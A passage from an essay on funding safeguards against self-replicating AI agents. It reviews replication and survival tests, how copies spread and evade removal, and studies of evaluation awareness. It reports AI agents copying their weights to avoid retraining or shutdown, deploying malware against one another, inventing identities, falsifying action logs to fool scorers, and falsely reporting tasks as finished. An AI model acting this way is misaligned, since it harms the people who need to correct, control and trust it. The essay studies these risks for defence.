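Halstead and Righetti say such attacks are rare because a worm of this kind needs an "elite exploit", which very few people can make. An elite exploit works on widely used software, spreads without anyone clicking on anything and gives deep control of the machine. They surveyed security experts and forecasters with strong track records, asking them to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to make one. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion attack in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected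 yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These numbers are rough because there were only about 20 respondents. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, but Halstead and Righetti now consider that forecast too conservative, given the rapid progress of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model.

Their scenario involves people using AI to write worms, and some sceptics also see human misuse as the real danger. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals automating known hacking techniques than about AI escaping control on its own. This is a reason for funders to spend on computer security, which would help against both threats. Survey respondents also expected less risk if companies kept such models proprietary and protected, or gave trusted defenders access four months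 before an open release, though several doubted that four months would be enough.

Some differences between an AI agent and an ordinary worm favour the agent, and others favour defenders. A worm does what its author wrote, so fixing the hole it relies on usually stops it. Zhou and Freeman point out that an AI replicator could work out how to use unfamiliar devices by itself. If its copies vary, the removal rate may also fall over time, because the copies that survive are the ones defenders find hardest to remove. But an agent that carries its own model has to move gigabytes of data and run heavy calculations, which should make it slower and easier to notice than a worm, which can be tiny. Gregory Kurtzer, a software executive quoted by Nolan, also objects that Anthropic's test worm had explicit orders to spread and could enter the target machines without a password. How fast such an agent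 would spread against real defences is therefore still unknown.

Qu and colleagues also compare self-sovereign agents to botnets but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that early malware and botnets looked fringe too, but had lasting effects.

In 2021, law enforcement agencies from eight countries jointly seized servers and made arrests to shut down Emotet, a piece of malware that had built a large botnet. Within a year it was spreading again. The worked example suggests why a single large raid may not be enough. Suppose defenders remove 99% of the 13,800 copies in one day and then return to their usual pace of removals. The remaining 138 copies, growing at 2% a day, would reach 13,800 again in less than eight months. Removing 99.9% would delay the recovery by about four more months.

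Emotet's return was costly but not catastrophic, which supports the sceptic. The case is less reassuring about control, because an unusually large international operation stopped the network for less than a year, even though there were servers to seize and people to arrest. Copies of an agent running on an open-weight model might have neither. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic's advice is to harden systems against such replicators but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay". Dealing with them would require removing copies every day for years, and police forces in eight countries are unlikely to mount a joint operation every few months.

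## How much time lies between the two thresholds

The time between the two thresholds could be decades if defenders stay ahead, or a few weeks if an agent can spend its profits on new copies of itself before anyone reacts.

The thresholds could also come in the opposite order, which would make the window negative, because an agent on free or stolen computing power needs no income to keep many copies running. The household replicator that Zhou and Freeman describe could become hard to shut down without earning anything.

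The time between the two thresholds therefore depends on the kind of agent. If an agent needs a leading company's model, that time may last as long as the company is willing and able to cut off the agent's access. There may be no time between the thresholds for a small open-weight model that spreads between television boxes.

### What would shorten the window

Fast progress shortens the window because agents take less time to acquire the skills they still lack. The release of an open-weight model can also shorten it overnight. If the model is good enough to run an agent that previously needed a company's model, the removal rate drops, even though the agent is no better at copying itself.

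Selection among copies can have a similar effect without a new model. *personality self replicators*, an essay about agents that consist of a few text files, argues that evolutionary dynamics could make such a threat escalate quickly once it exists. Suppose 100 copies are running, and each creates new ones at a rate of 12% a day. Defenders remove 20% a day of the 90 that are easy to find, but only 10% a day of the ten that are hard to find, and new copies are as hard to find as their parents. The first group then shrinks by 8% a day while the second grows by 2%. The total falls to about 25 in five weeks, which looks like success, but then it starts to rise and passes 100 again before the end of the fourth month. By then nearly all the copies are hard to find.

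People may also release such agents on purpose. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a paper about agents that outlive their owners, describes "sovereign" agents that run on decentralised networks and keep their secret keys in sealed hardware. Nobody, including the person who launched the agent, can extract those keys or inspect it. People usually launch these agents to make money, since the owner sets the goal and collects the surplus. The paper's main example is Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents hold their own wallets, issue crypto tokens to pay their costs and create successor agents. Some lines died out under market pressure, and the descendants' behaviour diverged.

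Spore.fun already combines deliberate release with selection, but that doesn't put its agents past the second threshold. Agents that go broke also count as losses, and extinction under market pressure suggests that many did go broke. Such projects remove the delay between an agent becoming able to support itself and somebody trying to make it unstoppable, because a developer can attempt both on the same afternoon.

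### What would lengthen it

Identity checks slow copying wherever each new copy needs a rented server or a payment account. If a hosting firm requires proof that each account belongs to a real person, the agent can multiply only as fast as it obtains accounts. These checks don't slow copying onto poorly secured devices, so they lengthen the time between the two thresholds mainly for agents that rent servers as ordinary customers do.

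The size of the best models also makes self-replication harder. A security expert named Watkins, quoted by Live Science, said that self-replication by something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos was not feasible at the time because of the resources it needs. That is good evidence about large models but little evidence about small ones, which are the subject of Anthropic's warning.

Long tasks are a third obstacle. An agent that can support itself with day-long jobs may still be unable to keep finding computers, moving money and replacing lost copies for a month. Errors compound in this work as they do in paid work, and someone may also be trying to cause them.

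Defences also improve, which lengthens the time between the thresholds. Suppose the second threshold requires agents to handle tasks eight times as long as the first does (three doublings), and that the length of task they can handle doubles every 4.7 months. If defences don't improve, the gap lasts 14 months. If better defences double the required task length every 12 months, it lasts 23 months. If they double it every 4.7 months, agents never reach the second threshold. This last case is conceivable because defenders can use the same AI models as attackers, but it depends on people installing the improvements, and they rarely update devices such as cheap television boxes.

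A slump in AI investment could lengthen the window much more. If the doubling time stretched to 24 months, three doublings would take six years. But models people had already downloaded would keep working, and unused data centres would make computing cheaper for any agent already supporting itself.

### The latest date to start

The timing rule is easiest to state from the second threshold:

*latest start of funding = date of the second threshold − lead time*

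This is the same rule as starting *L* − *W* before the first threshold, where *L* is the lead time and *W* the window, but counting from the second threshold still makes sense when the thresholds come in the opposite order. If agents become hard to shut down six months before any can support themselves, and a safeguard takes 36 months, funding has to start 42 months before the first threshold, so a funder who waited for agents to show a profit would be three and a half years late.

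Estimating the time between the two thresholds requires a rate of progress, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives one for cybersecurity. AISI tests models on self-contained tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. It then estimates the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

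Suppose again, for illustration, that the thresholds lie three doublings apart and that a safeguard takes 36 months. At eight months per doubling, the thresholds are 24 months apart, and funding must start 12 months before the first one. At 4.7 months per doubling, they are about 14 months apart, and funding must start about 22 months before the first. The table adds two doubling times for software tasks, both from METR's data, and covers thresholds that are closer together or further apart.

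| Doubling time | Window, three doublings | Latest start, one doubling apart | Latest start, three doublings apart | Latest start, six doublings apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 24 months | 28 months before the first threshold | 12 months before | 12 months after |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 14 months | 31 months before | 22 months before | 8 months before |
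| 4.2 months (software, late 2024 to early 2026) | 13 months | 32 months before | 23 months before | 11 months before |
| 3.6 months (software, November 2026) | 11 months | 32 months before | 25 months before | 14 months before |

Nobody has measured the number of doublings between the two thresholds, and it matters a good deal. The doubling time is better known. When AISI left out any single model, its 4.7-month estimate moved only to between 4.1 and 5.0, which changes the three-doubling window by less than two months either way. The larger doubt is about what the tasks measure. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can barely measure the newest models. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole company networks, but those networks had no active defences. AISI says its evidence does not show when AI will reach any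 particular threshold. Cyber skill is also only one of the abilities an agent needs to persist, and a fairly small part of earning a living.

Faster progress also brings the first threshold closer, which the table doesn't show. Suppose the first threshold is three doublings from today and the second, when agents become hard to shut down, is three more. At eight months per doubling, the second threshold is 48 months away, so a funder with a 36-month lead time can wait another year. At 4.7 months per doubling, it is about 28 months away, and the funder should have started nearly eight months ago. AISI revised its estimate from eight months to 4.7 in three months, which is less time than many grant programmes take to select grantees.

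A funder doesn't know when the second threshold will come and has to work with probabilities. Suppose it is equally likely to come in two, four, six or eight years, and a safeguard takes three years to develop. If funding starts today, the safeguard arrives too late in one of the four cases. If funding starts in two years, it arrives too late in two cases, and if it starts in four years, in three. Either choice could succeed or fail, so the decision depends on how much the funder would pay to avoid the added risk of waiting.

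### Forecasts, and what has overtaken them

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 would slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI began to speed up AI research. They reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. If the trend continued, they expected agents to complete tasks that take a person several days by 2030.

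The several-day projection is already out of date for tidy test tasks. By November 2026, METR's measurements had reached about a working week at a 50% success rate. Progress has so far followed the fastest of the three paths. It may not continue to do so, but a funder who planned around the middle path in February would now have the wrong plan.

The cost model that priced agents' work in early 2026 has aged in the same way. It assumed that the five-hour time horizon would double every seven months, reaching 40 hours in November 2027. An agent would then have a 16% chance of setting up a business in one attempt, and an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The model therefore treated self-sustaining agents as possible from late 2027. At the same rate, the horizon would reach 160 hours in January 2029, when an agent would complete a month-long plan half the time.

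The ability to carry out a month-long plan only roughly approximates the second threshold, because a competent agent can still lose to quick defenders. Using it as the measure puts about 14 months between the two thresholds. But the 40-hour horizon arrived a year early. At the newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the 160-hour horizon would follow around June 2027, shrinking the gap to about seven months.

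Those dates are based on clean tasks. If the horizon on messy work is only 16 minutes, as on the research tasks that OpenAI staff gave to AI, agents need a little over seven doublings to reach 40 hours. Even if each doubling takes only 3.6 months, they won't get there until early 2029. The choice between two reasonable measures of today's agents therefore moves the estimated date of the first threshold by more than two years, which is much longer than the window in most rows of the table. This makes forecasts of when agents will support themselves a poor basis for a precise start date.

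Anthropic's October 2026 publication on self-replicating AI is about the second threshold, and its dates are much nearer. Zhou and Freeman write that small models may be "months away" from being capable enough to replicate on internet-connected household devices. They report that a larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, could already replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. They reason that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match that ability by the end of 2026, and that small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after.

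Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match a larger model's performance in simplified tests by the end of the year. Press reports made this forecast sound firmer. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, which carries a Reuters story, reports that small models will be able to replicate autonomously by then if the historical rate holds. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), Zhou and Freeman call the date a rough estimate and treat the result behind it as an upper bound on real-world success. The forecast is easy to check, because anyone with the test can run the next small model through it.

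Their separate claim about shutdown rests on the replicator's design, which would have no central point for anyone to switch off. No single action could stop it, but the design doesn't determine how quickly device owners, manufacturers and internet providers would remove copies one at a time. Small replicators could therefore become possible in early 2027 but stay below the second threshold if defenders remove copies faster than they spread. They could also cross that threshold without earning any money, in which case there would be no earlier period of profitable but stoppable agents. A funder with a 36-month lead time may already be late in preparing for this kind of agent.

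Others who looked at replication research in 2026 also disagreed about how near the danger was. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reported in May that the director of Palisade, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, thought the point when nobody could shut down a rogue AI was approaching fast. A security expert in the same article objected that the researchers had planted weaknesses in the test servers for the models to find. These judgements are compatible, because the director was describing the trend and the expert was describing what the models could do so far.

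### If there are no sharp thresholds

One can reasonably object that neither threshold will have a single date, although the discussion so far has assumed one for each. An agent may support itself in one line of work in March and go broke in June when competitors cut their prices. Its copies may spread faster than defenders can remove them in a country with weak enforcement and die out everywhere else. The skills involved also develop unevenly. When AISI tested seven leading models on RepliBench, its set of tasks covering the steps of replication, the best of them did consistently well at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and to keep their access. Models have improved since, but there is no reason to expect every skill to have caught up at once.

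This objection is right about the dates, and it means the argument no longer rests on a deadline after which safeguards are useless. If agents become harder to stop gradually, a safeguard that arrives a year late is still worth having, because it misses only that year's harm and can prevent the rest.

But a version of the timing rule still holds. If a funder waits a month, the safeguard arrives a month later, so the extra month without it comes at the end of the lead time. The harm from waiting is therefore whatever the safeguard would have prevented in that month, which can be very different from the harm that agents are doing now.

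Suppose, for illustration, that hard-to-stop agents cause $1 million of preventable harm a month today, and that this doubles every eight months. With a 36-month lead time, a one-month delay in funding costs about $23 million. If the harm doubles every 4.7 months, the same delay costs about $200 million. A funder who looked only at today's harm would put both figures at $1 million. If the harm isn't growing, a month's delay does cost $1 million, and it may well be worth waiting a while for better ideas about what to fund.

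Starting late would still do harm even if the change is gradual. A safeguard that could have wiped out a small population of copies may only contain a large one. Some of the harm would therefore be permanent, even if no one could say exactly when it became so.

Gradual change has one advantage for a funder who prefers to wait. Agents that are slightly hard to stop should cause small, visible problems before agents that are very hard to stop cause serious harm. Those problems would prompt funding in time only if they came at least a full lead time before the serious harm and somebody recognised them as a warning.

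## What realistic simulated tests have found

So far, most of the small, visible problems that might warn a funder have appeared in simulated tests, and researchers have built three kinds. Component tests check one skill at a time, such as renting a server. End-to-end trials give an agent the whole task of copying itself, in a simulation of the machines it would encounter in the real world. Survival trials place agents, sometimes for weeks, in a simulated economy where they must earn money or another resource to keep running.

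An agent's ability is what it can do when someone tells it to, and its tendency is what it does unprompted or under pressure. The bakery's agent could copy itself onto a second server tonight if its owner told it to, but it might never do so on its own. Control researchers assume that an agent may try to cause harm, so they rely mostly on results about ability. Tendency affects how soon an agent would try, but it matters less when people release agents on purpose, because those agents have been ordered to spread.

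### One skill at a time

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, whose team at the Alignment Research Center later became METR, grouped three abilities of an AI system under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation": acquiring resources, making copies of itself, and coping with new obstacles. They built four simple agents to explore these abilities. They also warned that once a system has them, it may become much harder to put limits on what else it can do.

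The most detailed component test is AISI's *RepliBench*, from 2025. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover four stages: getting hold of the model's weights, obtaining money and computing power, getting a copy to run on a new machine, and keeping it running beyond human reach. Where possible, AISI replaced payment companies and cloud providers with simulations, and some tasks include simulated people whom the agent can ask for money.

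The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine. A task counts as passed if any of ten tries succeeds, so a model that succeeds on only 7% of its tries will pass more than half the time. This scoring is appropriate if an agent can fail unnoticed and try again, but it overstates the agent's ability if the first failure alerts a defender.

The results varied by stage. Models did well with clearly laid-out services, such as cloud providers' websites, and handled cryptocurrency competently. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but every model failed the identity check that stood in for opening a bank account. They also struggled to get past realistic protection around model weights and to set up copies that would keep running. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication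 but were improving rapidly.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 families over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were still good at obtaining money and computing power but poor at copying themselves onto the new machines and keeping access to them. These results are more than a year old, so models may well have improved at those last two tasks.

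Component tests are better at ruling out replication than at proving it. AISI argues that a model that cannot complete every component task probably cannot replicate, but it does not claim that a model that can complete them all can replicate. Suppose the four stages are independent and a model succeeds at each 60% of the time. It would complete all four in about 13% of attempts. If its success rate at each stage rose to 90%, it would complete all four in about 66%. Steady progress on individual stages can therefore look like a sudden jump in the ability to replicate.

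Some scores probably underestimate the models' capabilities. AISI saw models report a task as finished without having done anything, skip parts that seemed unethical, or refuse to continue after noticing that their environment was simulated.

### Copying from start to finish

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole task of self-replication rather than its separate steps. They put 32 models into the same scaffold and told each agent to copy itself onto another machine, without explaining how. Each agent had ten trials. A trial succeeded if the copy ran separately from the original and answered requests.

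Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded. The smallest successful model had 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer, and succeeded once in ten trials, while one with 123 billion succeeded seven times. Ten trials give only a rough estimate. Seven successes are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%, and one success with a rate from 2% to 40%. Still, the results contrast sharply with earlier tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which reported that their models could complete few of the key subtasks. The Fudan models ranked well below those companies' best on public leaderboards. Pan and colleagues used their own scaffold, which may account for part of the difference.

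The Fudan agents already had access to the target machine, which made their task easier. The test therefore did not show that they could obtain a machine to copy themselves onto. *Large language model-powered AI systems* followed a December 2024 paper by the same group. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of that earlier paper, accepts that the agents copied themselves and adapted to errors, but says they fell short of METR's standard for autonomous replication and adaptation.

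Pan and colleagues also tested agents under harder conditions. Some agents copied themselves onto machines that lacked necessary software or disk space, and some survived a shutdown command after the researchers had told them to avoid being shut down. In a few cases, an agent working on an unrelated task found signs that people meant to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to. These cases show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

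Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, took away the easy start. Their organisation, Palisade, gave agents the name of a test machine and told them to break into it and set up a working copy of a model there. The paper, published in May, is the source of a much-repeated statistic, that success rose from 6% to 81% within a year. The runs by three successive Anthropic models went as follows, leaving out those in which the model refused:

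| Model | Released | Runs | Broke in | Copied the weights | Started the copy | Copy answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 (81%) |

Opus 4 already broke in every time, so the rise did not come from better hacking. Opus 4 usually failed to move the weights. Opus 4.5 could mostly move them but then failed to get an answer out of the copy, and Opus 4.6 could mostly do both. The final score therefore jumped from 16% to 81% in three months, although the models had become much better at moving the weights before then. OpenAI's models followed a similar path. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded in 132 runs, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36. Casanova-Mazet, an expert quoted by Live Science, said that "what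 is genuinely new is the trajectory".

In these runs, Claude installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, instead of copying itself, because only Anthropic can supply Claude's weights. A Claude agent that spread this way would leave behind less capable models. The open-weight models did copy themselves, though they succeeded less often than Claude. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs and the newer Qwen3.6-27B in 33%, even though the newer model is less than a quarter of the size and runs on a single chip that rents for one or two dollars an hour.

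The percentages are also higher because they exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and succeeded in 33% of the rest, which is 15% of all runs. Counting refusals lowers Qwen3.5-122B's success rate from 19% to 7%. Whether to count them depends on who is giving the orders. Refusals would hinder an agent acting alone, but Air and colleagues point out that they were inconsistent and that people can remove the safety training from an open-weight model.

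The targets were much weaker than defended machines. Each had one deliberate, easily exploited flaw and none of the defenses a company would normally add, such as firewalls, limits on repeated requests and software that looks for intruders. Breaking in also gave the agent more access than it would get from most real websites. The agent knew which machine to attack, but on the open internet it would have to find machines that it could reach, break into and run a large model on. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test it. The 81% success rate therefore applies only to copying onto a suitable, undefended machine that somebody has already chosen.

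### From one copy to a population

An agent becomes harder to shut down if its copies can also copy themselves. Palisade tested this by starting new trials from the machines that earlier agents had set up. With Qwen3.5-122B, the copies succeeded in 9% of second-step runs and 6% of third-step runs, again leaving out refusals. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B received a single instruction and copied itself across four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it.

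The number of copies would grow only if they replicated faster than defenders removed them. A copy that succeeds at the second-step rate would need between 11 and 12 attempts to produce one new copy. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so those attempts would take about half a day at most if failed ones take no longer. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to notice an intrusion. If defenders were that slow and the supply of equally weak machines were endless, the number of copies would grow quickly.

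The supply of machines is the doubtful part of that calculation. Few computers open to the internet have chips powerful enough to run such a model, and those that do are valuable, so their owners have good reason to protect them. Zhou and Freeman cite earlier work in which agents spread like a worm across a cluster of powerful computers, but the household replicator they warn about would not need such chips.

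In the main test, as Nolan describes it, Anthropic set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and placed an AI worm on one. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got the worm onto all eight machines in four of five trials. It was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step. With only five trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 38% to 96%. According to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, Anthropic had removed some security steps to simplify the tests.

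Smaller models that might run on household devices could do parts of the work. One with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested, but models of up to 30 billion parameters made mistakes when they had to carry out the steps in sequence. The RepliBench results show the same pattern, and Palisade's results for Opus 4 and 4.6 suggest that it may not last long.

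In the same research, when small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% later. That increase would cut the average number of attempts needed per new machine from 2.2 to 1.2. If this carried over to the whole replication cycle, agents could spread almost twice as fast without any improvement in the model. A test of one isolated agent may therefore underestimate how well its descendants would do. However, the notes also leave evidence that defenders could find.

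*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) took a biological view of replication and asked whether language models can evolve. Hintze described a closed environment to leading models and asked for a program that would train a small new model that could write out the same program. Five of nine flagship models produced a program that worked and whose offspring also worked. So did two of seven open-weight models with between 14 and 32 billion parameters, but none of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally did. The offspring had around a million parameters and could only reproduce, so they pose no danger, but many AI models can evidently write a working replicator from scratch.

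Hintze's results are also relevant to the worry that natural selection will make copies harder to remove. Selection needs copies that differ, but a copied weight file is identical to the original. In Hintze's first lineage, between 14 and 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every change in the others was fatal. Variation that helps an agent survive would more plausibly come from the scaffold, where notes and instructions can change without breaking anything. Anthropic's note-writing agents are an early example.

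The two papers disagree about how easily people would notice such copies. Hintze expects the hidden spread of a current large model to be easy to detect because running one takes so much computing power. Air and colleagues reply, in effect, that large models are routinely moved around in places with suitable machines, and that each of their agents' copies was set up somewhat differently. Both could be right, since a large model would stand out on an ordinary office server but much less in a data centre full of other models.

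### What agents do without being told to copy themselves

In nearly all the trials above, people told the agent to replicate. Kurtzer objects that Anthropic's worm had orders to spread, which is a good reason not to read the result as a sign of what AI wants. But the objection does little to weaken the claim that somebody could build such a worm, because that person would give it the same orders.

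AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as models' measured ability rose, but researchers have provoked attempts. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus had learned from planted documents that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the chance, it copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The pressure was specific and artificial, but the difference is too large to be chance.

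In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models under more ordinary pressure. The agent ran an online service on a real commercial cloud platform and had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds as traffic rose. It could do so by starting more copies of itself, but nobody told it to. Since making copies was a legitimate part of the job, they measured how often an agent made more copies than the job needed, which they called the overuse rate.

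The results show a clear difference between ability and tendency. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both completed the task in all ten trials. The Claude agent made 20 new copies in total, two per trial, and never exceeded the number it needed. The Qwen agent made 66 and exceeded that number every time. A test that recorded only whether an agent could replicate would have given both the same score. OpenAI's o4-mini made too many copies in six of ten trials. GPT-4o did so in only one, but its total of 38 copies suggests that it far exceeded the number needed in that trial.

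Zhang and colleagues combined these measures into a risk score:

*risk score = share of trials with at least one new copy × (½ × overuse rate + ½ × total copies, scaled from 0 to 1)*

More than half of the models scored above 0.5, the paper's safety threshold. But an agent that makes just one copy too many in every trial already exceeds 0.5. That is closer to a bakery agent ordering one extra sack of flour each week than to an agent slipping out of control. The copies stayed on a platform where the agent had permission to start them, and its owner could have deleted them all immediately. I would not dismiss the result on that ground alone, since careless copying could plausibly leave copies where nobody is looking.

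When the instructions forbade agents to use more of the platform's resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, while Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in all ten trials, though it never made more copies than the job needed. When the instructions included a threat of shutdown, all four models tested this way made fewer copies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's total fell from 20 to zero, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell only from 20 to 17. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude from their wider results that survival pressure can trigger aggressive copying. With ten trials per condition, the safest reading is that the effect depends heavily on the model and the situation.

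The same institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, extended this work in February 2026. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) selected 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and added a replication scenario in which the threat of termination persists. This simulates the situation of an agent that defenders are pursuing better than a single warning in its instructions does. They also observed OpenClaw agents interacting on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and found that contact with other agents there may not make their behaviour less safe.

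Conflict between agents produced a more worrying result. Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model competing goals for rewriting one shared piece of software, each from its own machine. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that the agents used self-copying malware against one another, and that Anthropic designed the experiment to mirror behaviour it had already seen in real use. Only the malware copied itself, not the model, so this was not the kind of replication that matters for the second threshold. But it does suggest that agents may use self-copying tools when they interfere with one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) expects such encounters to become much more common, but is very uncertain what they will look like at scale.

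### Earning a living in an invented economy

Survival trials come closest to the first threshold, because the agent has to earn the resources it uses. In Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive*, a blogger told two agents to make money by any means necessary or "die". Each $100 they earned would buy them another million tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to measure usage. The agents had tools for searching the web, sending email and using a Bitcoin wallet, but another AI model generated every reply, so nothing they did reached the real internet.

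Neither agent earned anything. One started with 10,000 tokens, worth $1 at the blogger's exchange rate, and spent much of its effort working out what it could still do with the tokens it had left. It rejected dishonest options and ran out of tokens. The other started with a million tokens, searched more widely and submitted five answers for a possible $10 tip, which nobody approved. It also invented a name, address and education for a job site that had asked for its real identity. It still had applications pending when it reached the 50-turn limit.

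Two runs are too few to show whether a larger budget makes agents less honest. The zero earnings are also weak evidence about real work, because one agent had almost no money to start with, the other had no time to wait for replies, and a language model invented the paying customers. Both agents also suspected they were in a simulation. The trial is more useful as evidence that a blogger can build this kind of test without a laboratory or any risk to outsiders.

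*Emergence World*, a much longer test by the agent software company Emergence AI, ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for about 15 days. The towns had the same roles and rules, including bans on theft, violence and arson, and differed only in the model behind the agents. Each agent had to earn energy to stay alive.

The outcomes differed widely between models. All ten Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents survived and committed no crimes. The Gemini 3 Flash agents committed 683 crimes, and the count was still rising at the end. The Grok 4.1 Fast agents committed 183 in about four days, after which their town collapsed. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two, but they neglected to do what they needed to survive, and all died within a week. In a fifth town with a mixture of models, seven of the ten agents died, and the group committed 352 crimes.

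GPT-5-mini's agents illustrate that behaving well and surviving are separate skills, and an agent needs only the second to become self-sustaining. The result from the mixed town matters more for control research. Agents running on Claude committed crimes there, although they had committed none among themselves. If that result holds up, a developer cannot certify an agent as safe by testing it alone, because it may behave differently among agents from other companies.

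Emergence AI ran each town several times and reports that the general pattern held, but its numbers come from one representative run, and the company says they are not causal claims about the models. The actions available to the agents included arson and intimidation, which may have made crime more likely than in an ordinary workplace. Emergence AI also concludes that agent societies fall into disorder suddenly, so monitoring and intervening may be too slow, but five towns are weak evidence for such a general claim.

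### The tests compared

None of the tests below pits an agent that must cover its own costs against people who are actively removing its copies. So researchers have not tested either threshold as a whole, although they have now tested many of the parts.

| Test | What it measured | Realism | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, RepliBench, 2025 | Ability, by component | Simulated payment and cloud services; stages tested separately | Best model above 50% on 15 of 20 task families, with ten tries per task |
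| AISI, trend to summer 2025 | Ability, by component | Simplified versions of real actions | From under 5% to over 60%; weakest at copying onto machines and persisting |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Ability, end to end | Agent already had access to the target machine | 11 of 32 systems replicated |
| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | Ability, end to end | Chosen targets with one easy flaw and no defences | From 6% (Opus 4) to 81% (Opus 4.6), installing another model; up to 33% for models copying themselves |
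| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | Ability, end to end | Eight simulated devices with some security removed | GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials; small models managed only separate steps |
| Hintze, November 2026 | Ability to write a tiny replicator | Closed environment; offspring could only reproduce | Five of nine flagship models succeeded |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Tendency to make too many copies | Real cloud platform, where copying was allowed | Over half of 21 models above the paper's risk threshold; Claude Sonnet 4 never made too many |
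| SecurityWeek, on Anthropic's test of August 2026 | Tendency under conflicting goals | Three agents on separate machines, sharing one software project | Agents used self-copying malware against each other |
| Inverted Passion | Earning and honesty under threat of "death" | Internet invented by another model; two runs | No earnings; one agent invented an identity |
| Emergence AI | Survival and rule-breaking over about 15 days | Invented towns with energy in place of money; no replication | From full survival without crime to complete collapse, depending on the model |

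## Why a warning may come late or go unheeded

A funder who prefers to wait is counting on an early warning, most likely from tests like these. The fifth premise of the timing argument is that relying on a warning is unsafe, because it leads to funding only if a test or an accident reveals the danger, the people running the agents notice it and tell others, and someone with a budget acts. Three incidents in the summer of 2026 give some idea of how long these steps take.

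### False reassurance

A test gives false reassurance when a dangerous agent passes it. This can happen because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. A model with this ability may behave better during a test than it would in ordinary use, or may hide what it can do. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured evaluation awareness by showing models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Both people and models did better when the transcript showed an agent at work than when it showed a chat, so models may find tests of replication especially easy to recognise.

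In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied agents that had joined an unauthorised message board during the test. At least 20% showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. The falsification was meant to fool the automatic scorer, but researchers rely on the same records. These figures measure what agents do once they know they are being tested, rather than whether they can spot a test, as Needham's do.

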